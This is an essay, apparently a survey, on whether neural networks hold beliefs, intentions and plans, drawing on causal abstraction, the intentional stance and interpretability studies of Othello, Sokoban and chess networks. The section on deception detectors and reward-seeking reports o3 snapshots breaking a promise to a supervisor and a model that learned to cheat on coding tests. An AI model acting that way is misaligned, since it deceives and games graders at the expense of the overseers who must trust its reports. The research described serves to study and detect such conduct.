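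Finally, the definition assumes that the agent has a utility function and maximizes it. Louis would plant the same bomb under either set of utilities, but with different intentions, so the theorist has to know which set is his. The behavioural definition doesn't require this knowledge, but it covers many systems. Under it, a thermostat that turns off the heating when somebody lights a fire would intend the room to be warm. Ward and colleagues accept that their definition is broad, and consider it more appropriate the more closely a system resembles a rational agent.

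### Moving the definition inside a network

If researchers could find a network's expectations and values in its activations, they wouldn't have to assume its utilities or rely on changes to the prompt. They would first need a small causal model of how it might choose. For the robot, the model could have these variables:

- D is the decision, to push or to wait.
- O_push and O_wait are 1 if the robot expects the door to be open after that action, and 0 if not.
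- S_push and S_wait do the same for scratched paint.
- V_push and V_wait are the values of the two actions.

Suppose an open door is worth 10, a scratch −1 and the effort of pushing −2. Pushing is then worth 10 − 1 − 2 = 7 and waiting is worth 0, so the robot pushes. If we set O_wait to 1, waiting is worth 10 and the robot waits. If we set S_wait to 1 instead, waiting is worth −1 and the robot still pushes. In this model, the robot intends the open door and only foresees the scratch. To say the same of the network, researchers must show that the model is a causal abstraction of it.

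The usual test is the interchange intervention, which copies the value of a variable from one run into another. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, use a task with two pairs of items. The answer is "yes" if both pairs match or neither does. Their high-level model has a variable B1 for whether the left pair matches, a variable B2 for the right pair, and an output that compares B1 with B2. They also build a small network by hand. Two of its units receive the left pair, x₁ and x₂, and compute max(0, x₁ − x₂) and max(0, x₂ − x₁). The units are equal when the pair matches, so together they correspond to B1. An interchange intervention on B1 could go like this:

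1. Run the network on a base input, (1, 1, 0, 1). Only the left pair matches, so the output is "no".
2. Run it on a source input, (1, 0, 0, 0). The left pair doesn't match, and its two units have the values 1 and 0.
3. Run the base input again, overwrite those two units with 1 and 0, and let the later layers continue as usual. The output is now "yes".
4. Make the same swap in the high-level model. B1 is now false and B2 was already false, so the output is "yes".
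5. Compare the two outputs. Here they agree. The high-level model passes if they agree for every base, source and choice of variables to swap.

Trained networks rarely keep each variable in its own units. Researchers therefore use an alignment map, an invertible function φ that rewrites the activations in new coordinates. They swap some of these coordinates and convert the result back with φ⁻¹. In distributed alignment search, they train φ to make the network agree with the high-level model, then measure how often the two agree on new pairs of inputs, a score called interchange-intervention accuracy. Geiger and colleagues report that a network trained on the pairs task matched the high-level model after a rotation of its activations, but not unit by unit.

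For the robot, the base could be an ordinary shut door and the source a door that a motor is about to open. A researcher would copy only the O_wait coordinates from the source to the base. The camera image would stay the same, so the swap would avoid the problem with the C-4 prompt, provided those coordinates encoded nothing else. The robot's decision should change from pushing to waiting, whereas a similar swap of S_wait should leave the decision to push unchanged.

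This approach also suggests a natural reference set, the alternatives that the network itself evaluates. But a network might not evaluate any. If a picture of a shut door directly triggers a push, the network contains no O_wait, so it has no intention under the internal definition, even if it has one under the behavioural definition.

### When the map can match anything

The test depends heavily on which alignment maps we allow. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that with no restriction on the map, any network matches any algorithm that gives the same outputs. This is a causal counterpart of the result that any network can encode any theory. The theorem makes five assumptions:

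- The set of possible inputs is countable.
- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
- Every layer has activations that would lead to each possible output.
- The algorithm's variables fit into the network in the right order.
- The network already performs the task.

Roughly, the map can identify each input from its activations, and can then send every swapped combination to activations that produce the required output.

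The choice of alignment map could reverse which outcome the robot is said to intend. Suppose every door that opens by itself also scratches its own paint. A robot that values open doors and a robot that values scratched paint would then push the same doors. If the assumptions hold, one alignment map shows that the network intends the open door and foresees the scratch, and another shows the opposite.

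Sutter and colleagues also trained flexible maps in practice. One task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The algorithm checks the order of the names and outputs the one that should come next. With a flexible map, the algorithm perfectly matched language models with random weights, which had learned nothing. It also matched small trained models that couldn't do the task. Much of the match must therefore have come from the map itself.

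However, the maps did badly when the test sentences used names that were not in the maps' training data. Sutter and colleagues conclude that generalization should matter in such analyses, and advise using linear maps if there is reason to think the network encodes the relevant variables linearly. The poster *Theoretical Linguistics Constrains Hypothesis-Driven Causal Abstraction in Mechanistic Interpretability* proposes another restriction, looking for structures drawn from established linguistic theory.

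Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem and conclude that implementing an algorithm is easy. Even a very contrived map gives researchers control over the network, at least in principle. But Geiger and colleagues deny that every implementation explains what a network does, because a good explanation should also predict its behaviour in new cases. If a child compares pairs of shapes and faces by the algorithm above, and can tell up from down, the child should also be able to compare pairs of arrows. Similarly, a map for O_wait trained on motorized doors should still work when a guard is about to open the door with a key.

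This is a sensible requirement, but Geiger and colleagues also hold that what makes an explanation good depends on its users' interests. Whether I p is true should not depend on what a researcher wants to predict. A grounded semantics could avoid this dependence by specifying in advance the range of new cases in which the map has to work.

### Linear maps can fail too

Restricting researchers to linear maps doesn't fully solve the problem. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) looked for a rule that no competent English speaker follows: masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones. They found a linear map that seemed to show the language model Pythia-1B following this rule. Swapping the subject's gender shifted the model's preference between "is" and "are".

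The map had combined two unrelated directions in activation space, one that separates masculine from feminine subjects and one that controls the verb, so changing the gender also moved the activations along the verb direction. Sutter, Yao and colleagues call such a combination a parasite feature, and prove that a suitable linear map exists whenever the two directions separate their cases clearly enough.

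They found another in a more plausible algorithm, for adding two-digit numbers. In one example, the base was 27 + 64 = 91, which carries a one, and the source was 18 + 11 = 29, which doesn't. Replacing the base's carry with the source's should change 91 to 81. A map only slightly more flexible than a rotation made such swaps work well in the model Llama 3.1 8B. But when the researchers deleted the two dimensions that the map used, the model still got 98.8 per cent of sums right, compared with 99.1 per cent before. The model evidently had little need for those dimensions, although networks can sometimes compensate for a missing part.

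A parasite feature could make a foreseen outcome look intended. The robot's activations may have one direction that separates scratched from intact paint and another that controls pushing. If a linear map combined the two, swapping in an expected scratch could stop the push, as though the robot had been pushing in order to scratch the paint. A researcher could check by deleting only the direction for scratches. If the robot still pushed the same doors, its expectation of a scratch probably did not affect its choice.

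## The views on which activations cannot settle what a system believes or intends

Every proposal so far has needed a way to choose among maps from activations to content, and parasite features show that even linear maps can be misleading. Some philosophers think activations cannot settle what a system believes or intends. Some of them hold that beliefs and intentions are patterns in what a system does, and that activations are at most evidence for them. Others hold that language models have no intentions.

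### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett described a method of prediction that he called the intentional stance. The predictor assumes that a system is rational, works out which beliefs and goals it ought to have in its situation, and expects it to do whatever would serve those goals if those beliefs were true. People predict chess programs this way without knowing anything about the code. For Dennett, a system that this method predicts reliably really does have beliefs and goals. The truth condition is roughly:

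B p is true of a system if and only if the interpretation that best predicts its behaviour while treating it as rational includes the belief that p.

This condition has a lot in its favor. People attributed beliefs to one another long before they knew about neurons. The condition also explains why two robots with quite different circuits can both believe that the door is shut, without any map from their internal states to content. But it assumes that there is a best interpretation.

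### Almost anything can be treated as an agent

McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, model only a system's external behaviour. Their basic object, a transducer, draws an output from a probability distribution, receives an input, and becomes a new transducer. They pair it with an environment in which a "success" may occur at each step. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher probability of at least one success.

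Something like belief appears in optimal behaviour, without any assumption about the system's internals. Suppose a parcel is behind one of two doors, and a robot with an optimal policy opens the first and finds nothing. The rest of its policy is then optimal for an environment in which the parcel is behind the second door. McGregor and colleagues prove that, in general, the rest of an optimal policy is optimal for an environment updated by a version of Bayes's rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities. The update also assumes that no success has happened yet, because only the first success counts. The result can fail if the policy is optimal only among policies with limited memory.

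They also prove that a policy is deterministic if and only if it is the only optimal policy for some goal and environment. A deterministic policy is a fixed rule for what to do after each possible history. For any such rule, we can imagine an environment in which any input can occur and which secretly picks one step, with probability 1/2 for the first, 1/4 for the second and so on. The goal is to follow the rule at that step. The rule is certain to succeed, while any policy that might break it has some chance of failing. A random policy is equivalent to picking a fixed rule at random and following it. At least one of those rules does as well as the average, so the random policy can't be the only optimal one.

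A robot with a flat battery follows the rule "never move", and so counts as perfectly rational in pursuit of some goal. In general, many combinations of goal and environment fit the same policy equally well. McGregor and colleagues accept this, treat the intentional stance as optional, and doubt that behaviour can separate agents from non-agents even in principle. The truth condition therefore needs a further standard, such as simplicity, to pick out the best interpretation.

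### A threshold for belief

Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Epistemic Language with a Language-augmented Bayesian Theory of Mind*, score interpretations by probability. In their experiment, people watched a player walk through a maze, looking in boxes for the keys to locked doors. Their model gives the player a goal g and a belief state b, which is a set of possible arrangements of the keys with a weight for each. The probability that the player gives to p is the total weight of the arrangements in which p is true, and

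"the player believes p" is true if and only if the player's probability for p ≥ 0.75.

"Knows" adds that p is true, and "thinks it might be that p" needs a probability of only 0.2. The player tends to choose cheap routes to the goal:

P(action | b, g) ∝ exp(−β × expected cost of reaching g after that action),

where a higher β means a more efficient player. An observer runs the model backwards, from actions to likely goals and beliefs. This involves two probabilities, the player's own for p and the observer's that the player's is high enough.

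The model's scores correlated at 0.76 with people's ratings of how likely such sentences were to be true. Removing the player's ability to plan lowered the correlation to 0.40, so judgements about belief depended heavily on what the player seemed to be trying to do.

The threshold of 0.75 is less precise than it looks. Ying and colleagues fitted it to the ratings, but their model builds each initial belief state from only three equal weights, so the player's probability could never fall between two thirds and one. Any threshold in that range would have given the same verdicts.

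The observer's starting assumptions matter more. Suppose a robot is sure which of three boxes holds a key, and it rolls past box 1 towards the other two. The probability that it would do this is 0.8 if it believes the key is in box 2, 0.8 if it believes the key is in box 3, and 0.1 if it believes the key is in box 1. How likely is it that the robot believes the key is in box 2?

- If the three beliefs start out equally likely, the answer is 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.8 + 0.1) = 0.47.
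- If the sentence starts out equally likely to be true or false, the answer is 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.45) = 0.64, where 0.45 is the average for the other two beliefs.

*Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study with a similar game, found that the second assumption matched people's ratings better, with a correlation of 0.92 against 0.86. This result is about observers, and it seems odd for the robot's belief to depend on it.

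People also favour beliefs that explain what they have just seen. In *Belief Attribution as Mental Explanation* (Ying, Hillel and colleagues, 2025), participants ranked descriptions of a player's beliefs. Their rankings correlated at 0.81 with a measure of how far each belief caused the player's actions, but at only 0.36 with the probability that the description was true. The second correlation is low partly because all the descriptions were plausible. Still, people would naturally mention only some of the beliefs they think an agent has.

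In the model, the player has a belief state and the observer tries to infer it. None of this work claims that an observer's verdict makes a belief sentence true. A follower of Dennett would have to add that the belief is nothing more than what an ideal observer would infer from everything the player would do.

### Beliefs and goals inferred together

Deception detectors are methods for telling when an AI system is trying to give someone a false belief. To test one, researchers need examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest, and each label is a claim about the model's beliefs and goals. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that such claims are hard to establish, and that for current language models the facts may not settle them.

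Suppose a model normally writes that a certain drug is dangerous. A prompt then casts it as a sales agent for the manufacturer, and it tells a customer that the drug is safe. At least three interpretations fit the text:

| What the model believes | What it is trying to do | Is it deceiving the customer? |
|---|---|---|
| The drug is dangerous | Make the customer think it is safe | Yes |
| The drug is safe, because the prompt changed its belief | Inform the customer | No |
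| The drug is dangerous | Play a character in what it takes to be fiction | Unclear |

The model may also have no goal concerning what anyone believes. Smith and colleagues compare a model trained to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice with a dog that whines at the door because whining gets it into the garden. The dog's owner wrongly concludes that it needs the toilet, but the dog may have no view about what its owner thinks. One could test this by checking whether the dog whines just the same when its owner is plainly sceptical, which would suggest a habit.

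Researchers can run similar tests on a language model by changing the prompt, but a prompt meant to reveal the model's goals may also change its beliefs.

### Planting opposed beliefs

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tried to control the beliefs so that behaviour would reveal the goal. In reinforcement learning, an automatic grader scores a model's outputs and training favours those with high scores. A model that serves its users and one that serves the grader behave alike as long as the grader rewards what users want. The researchers separated them as follows:

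1. They described a fictional world in which the grader prefers one style of code and another party, such as users or OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite.
2. A language model turned each party's preference into about 4,600 documents, including news articles and internal memos. The documents said what each party wanted and never showed a model acting on it.
3. They trained one copy of the model on these documents, and another copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
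4. They gave both copies the same tasks and compared how often each used a given style f.

The measure is the gap

R(grader wants f, other party wants not-f) − R(grader wants not-f, other party wants f),

where R is the rate of f. A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. In early trials the documents described only one party's preference, and models often inferred that the others wanted the same thing. Opposing the preferences removes that explanation.

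To check their method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b: one to please users, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method mostly identified the right party, although the user-pleasing version leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four sets of tasks.

They then tested snapshots of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run without safety training. In one task the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed to finish the job. The snapshots broke the promise at these rates:

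| Snapshot | Documents say the grader rewards finishing and leadership wants honesty | Documents say the reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

In a test of coding style, a version of gpt-oss-120b that had learned to cheat on its coding tests sided with the grader by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original. In the same comparison for Kimi K2.5, the figure rose from 2 points to 15.

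This is good evidence that the late snapshot's honesty depended on what it believed the grader rewarded, but it comes from a single training run and mostly short coding tasks. The models did not always recall the planted beliefs while working, so a small gap could mean either that a model is indifferent to its grader or that the documents failed to instill the belief. The test also cannot distinguish a model that wants approval for its own sake from one that wants it as a means to something else.

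The test used by Højmark and colleagues is not purely behavioural. They count a model as reward-seeking only if it represents its grader, and they assume that the documents changed the intended beliefs and little else. They support that assumption partly with an earlier finding that planted claims have internal representations close to those of real facts.

### Do internal findings need behaviour?

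Friedman and Duede argue that researchers cannot interpret internal findings without watching a system in many settings. Their main example is the difference between belief and acceptance, which a probe in one setting would miss. They also cite a case from neuroscience. Weakly electric fish sense objects through distortions in an electric field around their bodies. Researchers first studied the fish's nervous system by applying signals to the whole body. They then learned from watching fish catch prey that such signals mostly come from other fish, while prey produces narrow, local ones. When they applied narrow signals, they discovered a filtering mechanism the earlier experiments had missed.

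Friedman and Duede would vary a language model's training, prompt, available tools and earlier conversation. They cite a study by Geng and colleagues, who asked models questions such as whether to ban single-use plastics, then watched whether they chose disposable or reusable utensils. After the models debated the issue or read about it, both their answers and their choices shifted. Friedman and Duede think such results are useful even if nobody decides whether the models have beliefs.

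Their argument is convincing as advice about method, but it does not show that behaviour makes B p true. In the fish case, researchers learned where to look by watching behaviour, but what they then found was inside the fish.

Cappelen and Dever (2025) go further in *Going Whole Hog*, arguing that finding a representation with interpretability tools is neither necessary nor sufficient for a mental state. They argue against necessity by imagining a speaker whose brain contains a module with all the rules of grammar. The speaker normally produces sentences using quick shortcuts, and the module only checks and corrects the shortcuts at idle moments. They say this speaker follows the rules, even though a scan during speech would find only the shortcuts. The module could even be outside the speaker's head, for example in a linguist who corrects the speaker's mistakes.

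One argument against sufficiency uses the example of a unit in an image classifier that responds most strongly to pictures resembling a dog's snout. The label "snout" comes from the researcher. Similarly, if the neurons that fired when someone thought of Aristotle formed the shape of Argentina, that would not mean the person was thinking of Argentina.

The grammar example shows that a failed search is weak evidence that a state is absent, and that what a state is can depend on its history. The snout example is a stronger objection to inferring content from a picture than to experiments that change a state and observe the effects. Cappelen and Dever allow that internal findings could support conclusions about content when combined with further philosophical argument, and deny only that the tools can do this alone.

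### Keshet's argument that sampling is not choosing

Cappelen and Dever think that language models have goals, such as answering questions. Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, denies that the models have any commitments. The paper is about moral responsibility, which Keshet says requires an agent that can commit itself to a course of action. Commitment in turn requires two things:

- Intrinsic intentionality, meaning states that are about something for the system itself. A thermometer reading is about the temperature only because people read it that way.
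- Self-attributed action, meaning that the agent can take an action as its own and answer for it.

Keshet argues that language models have neither beliefs nor intentions, and that drawing a token at random from the network's probabilities is not a choice. If the network gives "push" 0.6 and "wait" 0.4, the draw settles what happens. On Bratman's account, an intention settles what to do, so the network seems to have had no intention either way. Keshet thinks written reasoning does not change this, because the model produces it by the same random draws.

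This argument is most persuasive when the probabilities are close. If the network gives "push" a probability of 0.999, random sampling will almost always select it, and software can always pick the most likely token instead of sampling. A person who flips a coin between two restaurants may still firmly intend to eat out. Similarly, the next word can be chosen at random even if the system has a settled aim that any of the likely words would serve.

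Keshet's account of training also covers only the prediction of human text, and leaves out the reinforcement learning that produced the o3 snapshots. As Williams argued, rewarding a model for its own text could give its states a directive function.

Cappelen and Dever reply that much human thought also lacks intrinsic intentionality. A person can believe that quarks come in three colours only because other people gave the word "quark" its meaning. Even the content of perception depends on how evolution shaped the senses. If meaning from outside is enough for human thought, Keshet needs another reason to deny that it is enough for a network.

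The argument about sampling bears on intention much more than on belief, and one could accept it for intention but reject it for belief. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025), a critical study of arguments against attributing minds to language models, notes that most commentators focus on a particular mental capacity or class of mental states rather than on mentality as a whole.

### Two robots with the same behaviour

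Two robots could respond identically to every possible sequence of camera images but choose their movements by different methods. One compares the expected results of pushing and waiting, and takes the better action. The other looks up the image sequence in a table that lists the next movement for every possible sequence. Cappelen and Dever mention that a look-up table could in principle produce language too. For prompts of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, it would need about 10^470 entries, so nobody will ever build one.

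If intentions are patterns in behaviour, both robots intend to open the door or neither does. They are the same transducer, so McGregor and colleagues' definitions cannot distinguish them. But only the first robot compares outcomes, and it is hard to see what in the second would count as aiming to open the door.

Defenders of the behavioural view can accept that the two are equal. Pelczar, in *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, argues that a mind needs only an input-output architecture comparable to a human brain's, whatever internal structure supports it. Defenders can also point out that the table is physically impossible, so any real machine that behaves like the first robot must have some richer organization. But this reply treats behaviour as evidence of internal organization, which is close to what their opponents believe.

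The same pair of robots also raises a problem for Keshet's description, a mapping from inputs to probabilities followed by a random draw. If both robots compute probabilities for "push" and "wait" and draw between them, the description fits both equally well, but it omits whether a robot compares outcomes when computing those probabilities. A researcher could find out by intervening. If the first robot is made to expect the door to open by itself, it will tend to wait at any shut door, whereas changing one entry in the second robot's table affects its response to only one sequence of images.

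## Do game-playing networks hold plans?

Games are the easiest place to find out whether a real network compares outcomes before it moves, like the first of those two robots. Researchers know the state of the board, the legal moves and often the best continuation. If a probe seems to show that a network plans to push a certain box left ten moves from now, they can check whether the push is legal and helpful, and whether the network eventually makes it.

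### Othello: a board the network never saw

The simplest case concerns belief. In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board, and each move must trap some of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each game was a list of squares, with no board, colours or rules. The model, Othello-GPT, learned to continue such lists, and its top prediction was illegal only 0.01 per cent of the time. When the researchers picked one of the four possible opening moves and left every game that began with it out of the training data, the error rate was still only 0.02 per cent, so the model had not simply memorized games.

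A player has to know where the discs are to tell which moves are legal. The researchers trained probes to read from the activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong at least 20 per cent of the time and did little better than on an untrained network. A probe with an extra layer was wrong only 1.7 per cent of the time.

They then adjusted the activations until this probe's output changed for one square, and compared the model's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions contained 0.12 errors on average, compared with 2.68 without the adjustment. For boards that no legal game could produce, the figures were 0.06 and 2.59. The second result is especially good evidence that the model uses the board state, because those boards could not have arisen in its training games.

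The need for a flexible probe was a worry because a sufficiently flexible map can match almost anything. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) largely removed this worry by labelling each disc "mine" or "yours", relative to the player about to move, instead of black or white. With these labels, linear probes became highly accurate by the fourth layer. The model predicts moves for both sides in turn, so "mine" means black on one move and white on the next. A single direction in activation space can therefore separate "mine" from "yours" throughout a game without separating black from white. The first probes needed more flexibility to recover the same information because they were trained on colour labels.

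Two later papers support the finding. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that a linear probe succeeds even on a one-layer version of the model. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) reports further evidence from seven kinds of language model, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5.

The experiments could support the formula

B(the disc on E6 belongs to the player about to move).

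A probe can read the board state from the model's activations, the model uses that state, and an edit can make it false. There is still no clear case of the model getting the board wrong without an edit, because the remaining 1.7 per cent of errors could come from the probe rather than the model. To find one, a researcher could look for illegal predictions, check whether the probe misreads a relevant disc in those runs, and test whether correcting that disc makes the prediction legal.

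No formula about intention has similar support. The training games were random, so training did not favor one legal move over another. Li and colleagues trained another version on about 112,000 championship games. The players in those games were trying to win, but the model was trained only to predict their moves.

### Sokoban: reading a plan from each square

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes around a walled grid onto targets. The player can't pull a box, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. Most of the research uses a kind of network called DRC, which runs its three layers three times for each move, with each run called a tick, and carries its memory over to the next move. The network learns from rewards alone, without a built-in simulator of the game. Its activations keep the layout of the grid, so every square has its own set of numbers.

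In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes to predict which way the agent would next step onto each square and which way it would next push a box off it. Each label was up, down, left, right or never, based on what the agent did later in the level. Probes given only a square's 32 activations at one layer did far better than probes given the visible board. Together, the predictions for all the squares usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets.

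As the network runs, these paths grow forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, often several at once. In one level, the path first followed an obvious route, then changed to a longer one because the first was blocked. When the researchers kept the agent still for five steps, which gave the network 15 extra ticks, the paths became better predictors of the agent's later actions.

To test whether the paths affected behaviour, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. They added the probe's vector for "never" to the squares on the short route, and a vector for the appropriate direction to the start of the long one. When they edited the third layer, the agent walked the long way round in 98.8 per cent of cases and pushed a box the long way round in 80.6 per cent. With random vectors of similar size, the figures were 27.8 and 4.1 per cent.

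Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, give a definition that such experiments can check. Let z be the network's present state, s a situation it may reach later, and a the action it will take there. The network causally represents its plan if some simple model m, such as a linear probe, satisfies

a ≈ m(z, s),

and continues to satisfy it after a researcher changes z. In other words, the researcher must be able to read the future action from the present state, and changing the state must change the action to match. On hard levels, their probe predicted at least 90 per cent of box movements 50 steps in advance.

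Giving the network six extra steps to think at the start of a level raised its success rate by 4.7 per cent. In levels that it solved only with these steps, it pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early when it did not have them. Without forced pauses, it sometimes walks in a circle at the start of a level, although every step carries a penalty. Six forced pauses removed about three quarters of these early circles, and the paths improved faster during circles than at other times. The circling therefore seems to be mostly a way to get more computation before an irreversible push.

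### How the Sokoban network builds a path

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, read the network's plan without a probe. The network's hidden state has 96 channels, each with one number per square, and 59 of them carry parts of paths. If a "box right" channel is highly active at a square, a box that reaches that square will go right. Some channels hold moves for the next ten steps or so, and others hold later moves. The network can therefore plan to push one box right across a square and later push another box down from it. Erasing what the 59 path channels had stored from earlier steps lowered the success rate by 57.6 per cent, compared with 10.5 per cent for the other 37 channels.

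The weights explain much of how the paths form:

- Some connections copy activity from one square to the next, forward from boxes and backward from targets.
- Walls produce negative activity, which spreads back along a path and erases it, so that another route can take over.
- Channels for different directions suppress one another at the same square until one is left.

Interventions confirmed the last two steps. When the researchers made the activity at a wall positive, the path went straight through the wall. When they cut the connections through which two directions suppressed each other, both routes stayed active. They found similar path channels and connections in four more networks they had trained separately.

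This mechanism selects a route without scoring complete routes by length. In one test level, a 13-square route and a 7-square route were each two squares from completion, and the network chose the longer one. When the longer route was three squares from completion and the shorter one was still two, it chose the shorter. The network usually takes short routes because they tend to connect first, so the formula "the network has the goal of taking the shortest route" would be false even though it describes most of the network's behaviour.

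Edits to box movements and edits to agent movements have had quite different effects:

| Experiment | What counted as success | Box edits | Agent edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bush and colleagues, specially built levels, third layer | The agent completes the level by the long route | 80.6% | 98.8% |
| Taufeeque and colleagues (2024), probes on hard levels | An edit changes the action as intended, on average | 49.3% | 7.1% |
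| The same, best case | At least one alternative direction works | 82.5% | 20.7% |
| Taufeeque and colleagues (2025), individual channels | At least one alternative direction works | 86.3% | 53.2% |

The seemingly contradictory results for agent movements came from different kinds of levels. In the specially built levels, the agent had to walk to another part of the board before it reached any boxes. In ordinary levels, the agent is often pushing a box, and the plan for the box then determines where the agent goes. Taufeeque and colleagues give this as the reason for the lower score in their 2025 work. They also found that the earlier probes had put weight on channels that merely correlated with the plan. The 2024 agent probe scored 72.3 out of 100 for prediction, so a state can predict a network's behavior fairly well while having little influence on it.

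The Sokoban experiments come closest to supporting

I(push this box left).

Researchers can check the state's content against the board, and editing the state shows that it helps cause the push. The outcomes can be 50 steps away. Because training rewarded the network for its own moves, the state plausibly has a directive function even in Williams's strict sense. Commitment is the main unmet requirement, because a path that guides the agent now may not persist when something disturbs it.

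The experiments also do not establish the purpose of the push. Under the causal definition, the network intends to get a box onto a target only if it would choose differently if the box were going to get there anyway. A researcher could try to make the network represent that outcome as already guaranteed and see whether the path disappears. That test would need a causal abstraction with variables for both the outcome and the path.

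### Chess: using a later move to choose the present one

Leela Chess Zero (Leela), the strongest neural chess engine, normally combines a network with a separate program that searches possible continuations. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network alone, which chooses a move in a single pass. They selected about 22,500 puzzles that Leela solved and a weaker network did not. In one, White moves a knight to g6, a black pawn takes it, and White moves a rook to h4, giving checkmate. If Leela looks ahead, information about h4 should affect whether it plays the knight move.

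The researchers made a small change to each board, such as removing a piece, that strongly affected Leela's choice but hardly affected the weaker network's. They then copied activations from the changed board into a run on the original, one square at a time, and measured the fall in the log odds of the correct move,

log(p / (1 − p)),

where p is the probability that Leela gives it. At layer 10, copying the square of the third move (the rook's square in the example) lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to take a probability of 50 per cent down to 13. Even the most influential of the unrelated squares averaged only 0.55.

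One attention head often passes information from the third move's square to the first move's square. Cutting this single link reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. A probe given the destination of the first move predicted the third with 92 per cent accuracy, compared with 15 per cent on a network with random weights.

In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) found weaker traces of the fifth and seventh moves. Their importance depended heavily on the kind of position, including whether checkmate was near. Cruz also examined positions with two roughly equal lines of play, which Jenner and colleagues had not tested. Disrupting the third move of one line often made Leela more likely to start the other, so the network seems to take both into account. Cruz could not determine whether this was true planning or sophisticated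 pattern matching.

One might write the result as

I(move the rook to h4 if the pawn takes the knight).

But it supports a belief at least as well:

B(if the pawn takes the knight, the rook can give checkmate on h4).

Either state would make the knight move attractive. The version of Leela in these experiments also takes only the current board as input and starts afresh at each move. Even if it intends the rook move now, only the new position can carry that intention to its next move.

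### When Leela finds the right move and plays another

In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) found cases in which Leela computes a winning line but doesn't play it. They passed each layer's activations through Leela's output stage to see which move the network would have chosen at that layer. In 8,648 puzzles, an intermediate layer chose the right move but the final output was wrong.

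The look-ahead still worked in these puzzles. Disrupting the third move's square affected the probability of the correct first move, and a probe could identify the third move with up to 79 per cent accuracy. Leela also has an output that estimates the chance of winning, and in 97 per cent of the puzzles this estimate was higher after the correct move than after the move Leela chose.

Later layers increasingly favour safe play. Most of the correct moves began a line that sacrificed material, and Leela replaced them with quiet moves in 68.3 per cent of the puzzles. Steering the activations to put less weight on the opponent's threats recovered 71.7 per cent of the lost solutions. On 10,000 general puzzles, Leela solved 519 more with the same steering but failed 129 that it had solved without it. This is good evidence that a preference for safety was a major cause of the lost solutions, although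 the researchers did not work out exactly how the network implements it.

The training objective does not explain the failures. Leela's network learns to match the search program's choice of moves, and on these puzzles an average of 93.1 per cent of the program's search went to the correct move. The preference for safety probably helped in ordinary games and carried over to positions where it did harm.

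For a sacrifice that Leela finds but does not play, the natural description is

B(the sacrifice leads to a win) ∧ ¬I(make the sacrifice).

On Rao and Georgeff's axioms, an agent that intends a single basic action attempts it, and Leela does not attempt the sacrifice. The look-ahead in these puzzles makes a move more likely without settling the choice, so in that respect it is more like a desire in Bratman's sense than an intention. Finding a complete line of play in a network's activations, and showing that it affects the output, is therefore not enough to show that the network intends to follow it.

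### A maze with a movable target

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied a network that had learned to find cheese in a maze. By editing a few channels that track the cheese, they could redirect the network towards a different place. The result seems to support

I(reach the cheese),

with the edit moving the target of the intention. But an edit that changes where the network represents the cheese as being would redirect any cheese-seeking agent. It may have changed a belief about location and left the goal as it was. To find the goal itself, a researcher would have to make the network seek something else while it continued to represent the cheese in the right place.

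Training also left the network's goal ambiguous. The cheese was always somewhere in the five-by-five area at the top right of the maze, so "go to the cheese" and "go to the top right" would often have led to the same moves. Editing the cheese channels helps distinguish the two, because the edit should not affect a network that only heads for the corner. If the edit redirects the network only some of the time, the network may have both tendencies.

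### Is it a plan or a prediction of the network's own moves?

A network could represent its own future moves without that representation guiding them, just as a person can expect to oversleep without planning to. The Sokoban probes alone cannot distinguish a plan from an accurate prediction of the agent's own behaviour. Their training labels came from what the agent later did, so either one would match the labels.

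Editing the state is a good first test. Editing a prediction that nothing else in the network uses would not change the agent's moves, whereas editing the box paths changes them a lot. But a prediction could also pass this test if other parts of the network relied on it. For example, the network might predict that the agent will go left and prepare its next few moves accordingly.

A better experiment would make the agent's actual moves differ from the moves that would lead to a good result. In the Sokoban network, a few channels pass on the next action, and edits to them change the agent's move about 99 per cent of the time. A researcher could use these channels to keep the agent on one route, then block that route near its far end. If the network holds a plan, the plan should change to a route that still works, whereas a prediction should stay with the route the agent will follow. The network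 would first need some training with its moves fixed in this way, so that a prediction could become accurate.

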